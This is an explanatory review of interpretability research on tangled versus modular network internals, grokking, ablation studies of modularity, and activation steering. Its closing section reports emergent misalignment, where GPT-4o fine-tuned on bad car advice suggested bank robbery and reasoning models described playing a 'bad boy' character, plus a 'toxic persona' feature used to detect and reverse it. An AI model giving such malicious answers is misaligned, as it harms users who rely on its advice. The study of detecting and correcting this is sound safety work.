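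Some evidence suggests that the fixed target contributes more to tangled internals than gradient descent does. In 2011, Brian Woolley and Stanley gave Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm finished Picbreeder images as targets and ran it without people choosing which images to breed. It found networks with more neurons and connections than the original networks, which hints at fracture. Kumar and colleagues accept that evolution can produce FER too, and that unconventional uses of gradient descent might avoid it.

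Sheppard and colleagues repeated the butterfly experiment and again found irregular, asymmetric neurons after ordinary training. When they added a second loss that rewards regular activations, gradient descent produced more symmetrical neurons in the same layout, though not from every random start. The claim that ordinary training doesn't favour tidy internals therefore has reasonable support in these small networks, but the experiments don't support the stronger claim that gradient descent can't find them.

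### Signs of fracture in large models

Stanley estimates that the skull networks have dozens to hundreds of connections, and he says the problem might therefore disappear in larger networks. Most of the evidence about large models is behavioural. When Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, its answer was 9 in all three trials. When they asked it to add up 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, its answer was 10 in all three. A model with one mechanism for addition should get the same total whatever the objects are.

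In 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a sequence but failed at the same task with words. It could also draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's. These tests used about three trials each, and explanations other than entanglement are possible. A list of numbers has no grammar, for instance, while changing "I" to "you" in a sentence creates pressure to change "am" as well. Kumar and colleagues count that pressure as entanglement between grammar and following instructions, but a conflict between two separate mechanisms would produce the same behavior.

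GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with animals. It may have acquired a single mechanism for addition, or enough separate ones to cover the familiar cases, and only evidence from inside the model can show which. Although mistakes support the hypothesis, their disappearance doesn't count against it, because the hypothesis allows for a fractured network with perfect outputs.

The evidence from inside networks is mixed. A model trained on moves in the board game Othello learned to represent the state of the board, and Freeborn, in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, cites this as a sign that networks can discover real structure. Kumar and colleagues cite the same model as a case of FER, because later work found that it updates the board with many narrow rules, such as one that applies only when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. Both can be right, because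 a model may represent its conclusion in one place but compute it in many separate ways. Someone could then read the board reliably but would struggle to change how the model computes it.

Kumar and colleagues also cite Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-path method of addition. This example is less convincing because Haiku seems to reuse one unusual method across many sums instead of using a different one for each case.

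Sheppard and colleagues say the newer evidence is contradictory. Large models represent days of the week, colours and counting with regular shapes in their activations, which suggests good internals for those subjects. But in a 2026 study they cite, GPT-5's ability to follow instructions fell by 18.3% when researchers altered prompts without changing their meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that a model may have unified internals for subjects with plenty of training data and fractured ones for rare subjects. Direct tests of whether parts of large models can be separated are more relevant to this question than prompting experiments.

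### What tangling would cost

Kumar and colleagues connect the skulls to learning by considering neighbouring weights, since learning moves a network from one set of weights to another. A skull network is close to many useful variations if most small changes to its weights produce another plausible skull, and further from them if those changes produce noise.

This overstates what changing single weights can show. Gradient descent changes all the weights at once in a calculated direction, so it could adjust both sides of the trained skull together if the data covered both sides. Fracture does the most harm when the data cover only one side, as in the |x| example, so it would hurt generalisation from few examples more than performance on familiar tasks.

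*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests the claim about continual learning and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones. The experiment compares networks that start from Picbreeder weights with networks trained from scratch by gradient descent. In four of the five tasks, the networks must learn variations that the researchers made by changing one weight in an evolved network, such as a skull whose mouth opens or an apple that loses its stem.

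Those four tasks suit the evolved networks very well, because each is sure to have a solution that changes only one weight. The researchers added a fifth task, whose variation they chose to be incompatible with the skull network's organisation, and it is a fairer test of whether tidy internals help with unplanned changes. The network trained from scratch also has about 29,120 weights, while the evolved networks can adjust only their few original connections.

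There is even less evidence on creativity. It consists mainly of the varied skulls and an analogy with people, in which two students get the same perfect score in a mathematics competition but only one may go on to discover anything new.

Some critics have suggested that tangled internals might be good in a way that people don't yet understand. Stanley finds this implausible because keeping independent things separate is useful in so many other fields. But sharing can help when a network is short of space, as in the pentagon example. This is a better defence of tangling in a crowded language model than in the network trained to draw the skull, which had far more weights than it needed.

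### Why patchwork comes first

Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the tangling to the order of learning. The evolved network produced symmetric images before it produced a skull, while the trained network was optimized for the finished picture from the start. Language models learn arithmetic and calculus at the same time, though calculus depends on arithmetic. While a model's arithmetic is still poor, it may develop makeshift arithmetic just for calculus and keep it. Developers could try to put the data in a better order, but they would have to make a huge number of decisions, such as whether toasters should come before ovens.

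Freeborn, a philosopher, gives a more general explanation in three parts. Patchwork solutions are available, because a large network can fit the same data in many ways. Researchers have trained networks to reproduce random labels without error, which is possible only by memorising each one. Patchwork is also easy to find, because small adjustments can fix one group of examples at a time, whereas a shared rule requires many parts of the network to fit together. Finally, patchwork is stable, because once the network predicts well, the loss creates little pressure to reorganise it.

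The loss function makes the last point precise. For L = −ln p, the rate at which the loss changes with the network's score for the right answer is

∂L/∂score = p − 1

At p = 0.25 the slope is −0.75, and at p = 0.999 it is −0.001. Every update from the loss is scaled by this slope, so the pressure to change becomes 750 times weaker. It is equally weak whether the network has memorised its examples or learned the rule.

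### How a network moves from memorising to a rule

Freeborn's example of a network that overcomes patchwork is one that does modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 5 = 3. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so the inputs don't show that 10 + 5 and 1 + 2 have the same answer.

Early in training, the network gets nearly all its training problems right but does no better than chance on problems it hasn't seen. Much later, its accuracy on unseen problems rises to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

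Neel Nanda and colleagues examined such a network in 2023 and found that it had learned to add by rotation. On the 12-hour clock, each number corresponds to an angle of 30 degrees times that number. The angles for 10 and 5 are 300 and 150 degrees, which add up to 450, or one full turn and 90 degrees. That is the angle for 3. A network can combine two angles by multiplying and subtracting, since

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

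It can then score each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the total. The answer 3 scores 1, and its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87. If the network repeats the calculation with every angle multiplied by five and adds the two scores, the right answer gets 2 and no wrong answer gets more than 1. These operations work for all 144 pairs of numbers, while a network that had memorised its examples would have no such method for a new pair.

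Freeborn attributes the change partly to weight decay, a mild penalty on large weights that shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w − ηλw

The last term, whose strength is λ, doesn't fade as the predictions improve, and it favours whichever solution needs less total weight. Suppose memorising adds one unit of penalty per example, while the rotation method adds 500 units however many examples there are. Memorising then has the smaller penalty for 200 examples and a much larger one for 4,000. Real penalties are less simple, but the example shows why both weight decay and plenty of data should favour a general rule.

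Patchwork was very persistent but not permanent in the small transformers that Sheppard and colleagues trained without weight decay, so Freeborn's claim that such a network keeps memorising indefinitely is too strong. The transformers learned division modulo 97 from half of the 9,312 possible problems, and the other half were kept for testing. With weight decay, a typical network learned its training problems in under 1,000 steps, and the median network reached 99% accuracy on the unseen ones after 98,000. Without weight decay, all eight networks also reached 99%, but the median network took 1,255,000 steps.

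The change is also less sudden than it looks. In the run that Sheppard and colleagues illustrate, regular patterns form gradually in the neurons and attention while accuracy on unseen problems is still near zero. This agrees with Nanda's earlier analysis. Someone watching the internals could have seen the rule developing before it showed up in any test of the outputs.

At 512 problems per step, the median network with weight decay saw each training problem about 11,000 times before it reached 99% accuracy. Language models are unlikely to get that much repetition in every subject. Stanley argues that even if grokking reliably cleaned up a tangled network, it would take a lot of training, and doing it across all human knowledge might be impossible.

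### When to expect unification

Freeborn's conditionality thesis is that networks generally unify their internals only when something counteracts the advantages of patchwork. He identifies two conditions in the modular-arithmetic case: steady pressure towards simpler solutions, and a simple regularity that the network's design can represent. He tentatively adds a third, that the inputs should preserve the structure of the problem. The results without weight decay suggest treating the pressure as a matter of degree. Applied to some familiar cases, the thesis gives these expectations:

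| Case | Pressure to simplify | Simple rule to find | Expected internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic with weight decay | Strong | Yes | One rule |
| Modular arithmetic without it | Weak | Yes | One rule, much later |
| Arithmetic in a language model | Not specific to arithmetic | Yes, but tokens can break up numbers | Mostly patchwork |
| Capitals of countries | Any | No | Separate facts |

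Nobody can work out one country's capital from another's, so a network has to store each one, and the last row therefore isn't a case of fracture. The third row matches a study of several language models, cited by Freeborn, that found neurons that respond when a number falls in a certain range and together approximate arithmetic. The row fits less well with the regular structure in Haiku's addition. That structure suggests that a common enough task can become at least partly unified without special training.

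A network's design can also help. Some networks have a symmetry or a law of physics built in, which rules out many patchwork solutions. Freeborn reports that these networks seem to find general structure more readily. The effect of a mixture-of-experts design is harder to predict. Kumar and colleagues think separate experts might keep unrelated skills apart, or might each have to learn the same skill separately.

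Freeborn doesn't expect size alone to help much, since a larger network has room for a larger patchwork. More data should help more. Sheppard and colleagues cite research in which the number of training steps before grokking rose exponentially as the training set shrank. They also cite a 2026 study in which language models memorised until the amount of data passed a threshold relative to the model's size, then began to generalise.

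If that pattern holds in large models, tidy internals will be less common for subjects that appear less often in the training data. Kumar and colleagues worry about this because new science and art are rare by definition. It would also be a problem for inspectors, who can already test a model's behaviour on common requests and most need to look inside it for unusual ones.

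## How modular trained networks turn out to be

If training tangles a network's functions together, damaging any part of the network should impair several abilities at once, whereas damaging one part of a modular network should impair only one. Several groups tested this in 2026, and their results seem at first to conflict.

### Double dissociation

Neuroscientists have long studied the brain by looking at the effects of damage. Some people with brain injuries can't recognise faces but recognise objects normally, and others have the opposite problem. This pattern is called a double dissociation. Damage to one part harms function A and spares function B, while damage to another part does the reverse. Both halves of the pattern are needed because, if injuries only ever harmed face recognition, it might simply be the harder task.

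In an artificial network, the result depends on how researchers choose the parts to damage. Suppose a network makes two yes-or-no decisions, a and b, each recorded as +1 or −1, and stores them in two neurons:

neuron 1 = a + b
neuron 2 = a − b

Later layers recover a from the sign of the two neurons' sum, which is 2a, and b from the sign of their difference, which is 2b. If a researcher sets neuron 1 to zero, both answers depend only on a − b. They are still right when a and b differ, but when a and b are equal the result is zero and the answers are no better than chance, so accuracy on both tasks falls to 75%.

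The researcher could instead delete the direction (1, 1) by subtracting the average of the two neurons from each. This leaves b and −b, which removes all information about a and keeps b intact.

| Deleted | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Neuron 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Neuron 2 | 75% | 75% |
| Direction (1, 1) | 50% | 100% |
| Direction (1, −1) | 100% | 50% |

Someone who tested only neurons would conclude that the network has no modules, although it has two perfectly separate ones.

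Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, build their study on this point. They score a pair of ablations with a dissociation index:

index = (smaller of the two intended drops) − (larger of the two side effects)

Negative values count as zero. In the example, deleting neurons gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and deleting directions gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The highest possible score in this example is 0.5 if damage leaves the network guessing on a task, because guesses are right half the time.

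### Modules of neurons, rotated modules and slanted ones

Saha and colleagues distinguish three levels of modularity. A network has unit-level modularity if the two functions use different neurons. It has orthogonal modularity if they separate after a rotation of the axes, as in the example. It has linear modularity if they separate after a more general linear map, which can also slant the axes and stretch them, though the researchers limit how much. Slanting matters when the directions for A and B are, say, 60 degrees apart, because no pair of perpendicular axes can line up with both. A network that is modular at one level is also modular at the levels listed after it.

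They tested these levels on recurrent networks. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues had trained such networks on many tasks like those psychologists give to people and animals. In networks with some nonlinear functions, the neurons formed clusters that specialised in particular tasks. Networks with tanh neurons, whose outputs vary smoothly between −1 and 1, had no such clusters. Laura Driscoll and colleagues suggested in 2024 that these networks might still have functional structure that didn't correspond to single neurons.

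Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 tasks. They compared two tasks that share no computation, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They counted a neuron as specialised if its activity varied at least three times as much in one of these tasks as in the other. By this measure, 74% of neurons were specialised in networks that used softplus (a smooth version of the function that replaces negative sums with zero), but only 30% in networks that used tanh.

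They then searched for a map that splits the network's activations into a part sufficient for task A, a part sufficient for task B and a remainder. To test the split, they set one part to zero at every time step while the network ran on new trials.

| How the parts were chosen | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Most specialised neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

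A search for the best grouping of neurons in the tanh network reached an index of only 0.08. The index could reach about 0.8 if damage reduced each task to guessing, because answers within 36 degrees of the target count as correct and random answers would be right 20% of the time. The tanh network is therefore well short of perfect separation, but much more modular than the score for groups of neurons indicates.

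In a second experiment, ten tanh networks judged either the motion or the colour of a display, depending on a cue. This time rotations also failed, and only the general map separated the tasks. Removing the motion part reduced accuracy on motion from 87% to 51%, about chance, but reduced accuracy on colour only to 84%. Removing the colour part had roughly the reverse effect.

Some pairs of tasks did not separate under any map. For one such pair, comparing two stimuli at once and comparing them after a delay, the index never rose above 0.052 in softplus networks and was zero in tanh networks. This is not a sign of tangling, because a well-organized program would also use one comparison routine for both tasks, and damage to that routine would harm both. A low index is evidence against modularity only when the two functions have no good reason to share parts.

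### Grammar, meaning and reasoning in language models

In image models, Saha and colleagues looked for one subspace for a picture's content and another for its style. In language models, they looked for one subspace for meaning and another for grammar. They then tested which other pictures or sentences were closest to a given one within each subspace. They did not run ablations on these models.

In Swin-Base, an image-recognition model, pictures that were neighbours in the style subspace shared a style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace. The ratio was 7 when the map was a rotation, and 1.1, almost no separation, when the parts had to consist of whole neurons. Language models with 160 million to 1.5 billion weights followed a broadly similar pattern. The ResNet family was the main exception among the image models, because its style information was hard to isolate with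 any map.

As with a probe, these results don't show that the model uses the separated information. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest removing the content subspace to see whether the model can no longer recognise objects but can still judge textures.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablation experiments on six models, using 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The researchers identified the 0.1% of neurons most important for each task, removed them, and measured accuracy on other tasks. Removing neurons important for one language task reduced accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other areas by less than 0.5%. The models then made grammatical errors but mostly still reasoned well. When neurons important for physical reasoning were removed instead, the models wrote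 well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

This is a double dissociation between broad abilities, found without any rotation. But language was the most selective of the four areas, so the boundaries between kinds of reasoning are probably weaker. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes models as highly redundant overall but liable to lose a specific function when a few critical components fail.

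Comparing damage across abilities is hard because the same drop may mean different things on different scores. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), which compared damage to comprehension and production, withdrew two of its own measures. The result of one depended on the scale of the scores, and the result of the other could have come from a term that both scores shared.

### Five processes hidden in one stream of tokens

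Researchers can also study modularity by building data with known parts and checking whether a network finds them. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, generated text from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. Each combination of five symbols had its own token, which makes 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, plus one to mark the start. The transformer saw only the tokens, with no indication that each combination token stood for five separate symbols.

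To predict the next token well, the model has to estimate the current state of the hidden processes. Each process takes two numbers to track. For example, if a process has three possible states, their probabilities sum to 1, so two of them determine the third. Tracking the five processes separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 numbers, while treating them as a single process with 3⁵ = 243 combined states takes 242. If the processes are independent, both methods predict equally well.

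The trained transformers tracked the processes separately. About 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the residual stream, and each process had its own subspace, nearly at right angles to the others. The main experiments used a residual stream with 120 dimensions, too few to represent the processes jointly, but a model with 480 dimensions also kept them apart, so lack of space doesn't explain the separation.

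Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made tracking each process separately less accurate. If a token would be a very unlikely output for process 1, it is probably a random replacement, so the model should also disregard what it seems to reveal about process 2. The best estimate for one process now depends on the others, and five separate estimates cannot capture that dependence.

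At every noise level, the models first settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With little noise they stayed there, and with more noise they gradually expanded into extra dimensions, which improved their predictions. So gradient descent seems to favour the separate version early in training, even when another version predicts better.

This is some of the strongest evidence against the hypothesis that ordinary training produces fractured and entangled internals, and Shai and colleagues present it as a reason for optimism. But the training data were close to ideal, because five independent processes appeared in all combinations. The skull network was trained on only one picture. Real text lies between these two cases, and its parts are rarely independent.

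### Whether a model stores a fact once

A database stores the capital of France once and uses that entry for every question about it. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether language models do the same across different question formats, including open questions, sentences with a missing word, multiple choice and true-or-false statements.

They first followed 230 facts through 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish its intermediate stages. If the model stores a fact once, it should be able to use that fact in every format it has mastered as soon as it can use it in one. This prediction failed in 47.9% of 1,031 cases, and in 50.3% of cases for a model with 32 billion weights.

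Some of these failures have a simpler explanation. A model can pick Paris out of four cities with a weaker memory than it needs to produce the name. Facts learned first through multiple choice and similar formats carried over to most other formats only 3% to 42% of the time, compared with 40% to 90% for facts learned through formats where the model must produce the answer. Weaker memory can't explain all the failures, because facts learned by producing the answer also often failed to carry over.

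The second experiment looked inside four models. For each fact and format, an optimiser searched for a small set of neurons and attention heads with three properties:

- Without them, the model can no longer answer.
- Their saved activations restore the answer when the researchers replace the country's name, for example, with meaningless letters.
- Removing them does little harm to the same fact in other formats or to other facts in the same format.

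The researchers found such sets. In tests of OLMo-2-7B on countries' official languages, removing a set reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, and by at most 8% elsewhere. The researchers required the sets for different formats not to overlap, but report that they hardly overlapped even without this requirement.

The result could mean that the model has a separate copy of the fact for each format, or that it stores the fact once and has different pathways from the store to each kind of answer. In the second case, the optimiser would select the pathways and avoid the shared store, because it is penalised for harming other formats. Saved activations from a pathway would also restore the answer, because they carry the fact too. Searching for a small set of parts whose removal harms every format would help to distinguish the two possibilities. Elhelo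 and colleagues say that they haven't determined how many sets of parts encode each fact.

Either way, deleting a fact is difficult. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the set of parts for one format reduced the accuracy of direct answers about the locations of landmarks by 20% to 72%. When the model could write out its reasoning first, accuracy fell by only 12% to 30%, apparently because reasoning also draws on the parts for other formats.

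### A formal test with a pass mark

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, propose a test that a network can pass or fail. They split a classifier into one component per category, each with its own selection of the original neurons, and let the component with the highest score determine the answer. The network passes if it meets three conditions:

1. The components together disagree with the original on at most 10% of close calls, meaning the fifth of inputs with the smallest gap between the top two scores.
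2. No two components overlap by more than 50%, where overlap is the number of neurons they share divided by the number that either uses.
3. Each component leaves out at least 30% of the neurons.

The first condition focuses on close calls because two classifiers can agree on nearly all easy inputs and still draw the line between categories in different places. The second prevents a method from meeting the first with components that are nearly identical to one another. One pruning method produced components that disagreed with the original on only 1% of close calls, but pairs of them were up to 99.4% identical.

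Only one of the four combinations of model and task passed. BERT-small, a small language model, passed when it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, with 5.2% disagreement and a maximum overlap of 36%. The same type of model failed when it sorted news stories into four topics, with 21% disagreement. Two image models, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, failed on photographs of ten kinds of object. According to the paper's abstract, language transformers largely keep their decision boundaries when decomposed, but one success and one failure are weak evidence for that claim.

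Even BERT-small's pass is weak evidence of modules. Each component keeps half the neurons. Two halves chosen at random would share a quarter of all neurons and together cover three-quarters, an overlap of 33%, so the 36% overlap is about what chance would produce. BERT-small may have specialised neurons for each category, or it may be so redundant that many different halves of it can do the job. Removing one component's neurons from the full network and checking which categories it then handles worse would distinguish these explanations, but the test doesn't include that step.

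### How one network could produce all these results

The studies divide networks into different parts and look for different functions, so their findings could all be true of a single language model. It might have separate neurons for grammar and physical reasoning, separate subspaces for properties that vary independently, several pathways to each fact, and many shared neurons for related categories. A network may separate broad abilities well and closely related ones badly, as with the rooms and cubicles in Simon's building. For example, it might fail to separate cars from trucks because both have wheels.

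Separation is also not always desirable. If a model stored the same fact separately for each question format, the copies would show a strong double dissociation, which is the fracture that critics of ordinary training describe. A well-organised network would score high on a dissociation index for unrelated functions and low for different uses of the same knowledge. A high score alone can't distinguish good organisation from duplication.

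The effect of size is harder to judge. The recurrent networks have 256 neurons, while the largest model in the study of facts has 32 billion weights. A large model has to fit far more functions into its activations, which favours sharing. But Shai and colleagues argue that large models are under extreme pressure to separate independent factors because this saves so many dimensions. No one has run the same ablation test for the same functions on small and large models, so we can't yet tell which view is right. Elhelo and colleagues found almost the same failure rate at 7 billion and 32 billion weights, which suggests that size alone does not unify a model's knowledge.

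### Whether the search creates the separation

A general linear map on 256 neurons has 65,536 adjustable numbers, and a flexible enough search may find two separable parts in almost anything. Sutter and colleagues showed with a theorem how far this can go when the map is unrestricted.

Saha and colleagues ran several controls on the ten networks that judged motion and colour, where the learned maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps with exactly the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009, and maps trained with the correct answers shuffled scored 0.010. The search therefore doesn't produce a dissociation from arbitrary labels, and its failure on tasks that share computation supports this conclusion.

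The steady rise from neurons to rotations to general maps is less informative, because the researchers started the search for each general map from the best rotation and kept whichever version scored highest on an approximate measure of dissociation. A more flexible map could therefore hardly do worse than a stricter one, except through small differences between that measure and the final test. The relevant evidence is the size of the index on new trials.

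The controls also don't include a network in which two unrelated tasks depend on the same mixed mechanism. Shuffled answers correspond to no real function, and tasks that share a computation can't be fully separated in any network. A harder control would be to build a network with that mixed mechanism and run the search on it. If the search still found two modules, its results on trained networks would be much less convincing. The sets of neurons for individual facts need a similar check, because Elhelo and colleagues made separation from other formats part of the optimiser's objective. They tested the sets on new wordings, which guards against memorised prompts but not against separation created by the optimiser.

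### Rotated modules inside a nonlinear network

Separate directions in the activations may not remain separate in the next step of the computation, because nonlinear functions act on each neuron individually. The two-neuron example shows the problem if its neurons apply tanh and a and b can take any value:

neuron 1 = tanh(a + b)
neuron 2 = tanh(a − b)

The average of the two neurons' outputs should depend only on a. When a = 1, however, the average is 0.76 if b = 0 and 0.48 if b = 1, so b interferes with the value read for a. The interference almost disappears for small signals. When a = 0.1, the average is 0.100 if b = 0 and 0.099 if b = 0.1. Whether a rotated module works as a module of the computation therefore depends on how large the inputs to the neurons are.

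Saha and colleagues' ablations partly answer this objection, since the network still mostly performed the spared task with its tanh functions running. But accuracy is a coarse measure. In the example, the average always has the same sign as a, so a yes-or-no decision would be correct even while its strength changed. Removing the remainder, which belongs to neither task, reduced accuracy on both motion and colour from 87% to about 72%, so the two modules depend on something they share.

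Their experiments also show that a readable direction can reveal little about the computation. One direction accounted for 77% of the variation in motion strength, and another accounted for nearly as much of the variation in colour. Removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The networks used subspaces of about 15 dimensions for each task.

The objection has less force for a transformer's residual stream, whose individual coordinates have no special status. But information that an MLP reads from two subspaces comes together again in its neurons. Shai and colleagues' main results concern the geometry of the activations, so they show that the model keeps its five estimates separate, but not that it updates them independently. A direct test of independence would be to remove the subspace for one process and measure how well the model still predicts the other four.

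## Changing behaviour by intervening inside the model

An engineer who has found a direction or subspace that a network uses can adjust it as well as remove it. Steering makes this adjustment by changing the model's activations as it runs, leaving the weights unchanged. Model editing changes the weights, usually to replace a stored fact. Both test whether people can change a network's internals and predict the effects.

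### Adding a direction to the activations

At a chosen layer, the software replaces the activations h at each token with

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction for some behaviour or topic and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

Engineers often compute v by running the model on texts that show the behaviour and on texts that don't, averaging the activations for each set, and subtracting the second average from the first. If the averages are (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) and (1.4, 0.2, 0.5), v is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Adding v with a strength of 5 changes activations of (1, 1, 1) to (4, 5, 1).

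The direction can also come from an SAE's dictionary. The engineer can add an entry's direction as above, or hold the entry's strength at a fixed value α. If the entry's normal strength on a token is f, and the engineer keeps the part of the activations that the dictionary can't reconstruct, this gives

h′ = h + (α − f)v

The push is then largest on tokens where the entry is normally inactive.

In the best-known demonstration of steering, Templeton and colleagues changed one entry in 2024 and made Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that the intervention had the expected effect on the output. It did not establish that the intervention works for the reason given, or that it works on inputs nobody tried. The entry might only make certain words more likely without being what the model normally uses when processing text about the bridge. People often treat success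 on a few prompts as evidence for all three claims, but each needs its own test.

### How steering compares with asking

The demonstration also did not compare steering with the obvious alternative of asking the chatbot to talk about a bridge. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning. They took lists of 500 concepts from published descriptions of dictionary entries for two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The models had to follow ordinary instructions while working a given concept into their answers.

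Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read as fluent text (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is zero, so is the score, as with a fluent essay about the bridge that ignores the question. For methods with an adjustable strength, the team tried 14 values, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

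The team also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in text, scoring them on a scale where random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning a small change to the activations) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA adapter | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
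| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary entry | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting ranked first, and dictionary entries did worse than a simple difference of averages. The probe's results matter more for governing a network, because its direction was among the best for detecting a concept but among the worst for producing it. Any probe may detect something that has little effect on what the model writes next.

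### Better entries or easier concepts

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that researchers had been choosing the wrong dictionary entries. People usually label an entry by the text that activates it, but some entries mostly detect things in the input and others mostly affect the output. When the team strongly amplified an entry in a Gemma model that responded to the word "primary", the model repeated "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". An entry that promoted the word "hair" produced a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

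To find useful entries, the team amplified each one on a neutral opening, "In my experience," and checked whether the words it should promote became more likely. Keeping only the entries that passed raised the average AxBench score for the 9-billion-weight Gemma model to 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at another, from the 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench had reported.

Only part of that gain came from choosing better entries. When Arad and colleagues repeated the test without their filter, the scores were already higher, at 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the judge model is unstable. At the second layer, the filter accounts for only a quarter of the improvement. Filtering also removes concepts whose entries steer badly, while the scores for prompting and fine-tuning still cover the full list.

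In a second reply a year later, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatically written labels with topic tags that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They matched each tag to the dictionary entries that were active on posts with that tag, dropped rare tags and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, the entries steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA adapters, but overall they still steered less well than prompts.

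Jørgensen and Hansen also set the strength separately for each entry. They describe this as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report also choosing a strength for each concept, so the labels and the selection more likely caused the improvement. Arad and colleagues' filter made only a modest difference here.

AxBench starts with a concept and measures how well each method can produce it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start with the dictionary and keep the concepts for which it has a good entry. Their result is therefore evidence that some dictionary entries do what their labels suggest, which matters to researchers trying to understand the model. But an engineer who needs to change one particular behaviour may find no such entry for it. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different set of dictionaries.

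Their examples show how strong steering can distort a model's answers. When they amplified an entry for China and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. When they amplified an entry for alcohol, it correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. They call steering "controlled damage" and think it makes a model less useful in a product.

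Other researchers are trying to find good entries with less trial and error. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the entries most strongly associated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering it. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found they could partly predict how hard an entry is to steer from how closely other entries' directions surround its own. This doesn't require running the model, but the prediction was weak in late layers, and in one model it worked only for whether an entry would respond at all.

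The broadest comparison so far still favours prompting. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and measured side effects on areas including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety. No activation-steering method made the models express a concept more strongly than a good prompt did without also doing more damage overall. Unlike prompts, steering has an adjustable strength, and it can push a concept further. Prompts have an advantage in this comparison because developers train these models to follow instructions. Steering may be more useful for properties that a model can't change on request, or where telling the model about the change would spoil an experiment.

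### Broad behaviours and a few directions

A single direction would be more valuable if it controlled a whole pattern of behaviour. Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are directions for character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, explains that software can extract one from only a description of the trait, by averaging activations with and without the trait and taking the difference. Developers can subtract the direction to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has accidentally introduced, or measure activations along it to detect the trait as it appears. Researchers later built directions for both ends of the five standard personality dimensions and combined them.

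In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. After fine-tuning on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to someone who wanted money quickly.

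The team trained a dictionary of 2.1 million entries on GPT-4o's activations and looked for the ones that fine-tuning had changed:

1. They recorded the average strength of every entry on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning.
2. They kept the 1,000 entries that had risen most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these and measured how often it gave malicious answers, limiting the strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent.
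4. They examined the ten entries with the strongest effect and checked that subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better.

The entry with the strongest effect responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters in the training text, and the team named it the "toxic persona". It became more active in every misaligned model they examined, and the size of the increase perfectly separated those models from the aligned ones.

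Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits. The evidence for this explanation is stronger than in most steering studies. The entry's meaning comes from text unrelated to the fine-tuning, subtracting the entry reverses the behaviour, and reasoning models trained on bad answers sometimes produce written reasoning about playing a "bad boy" character.

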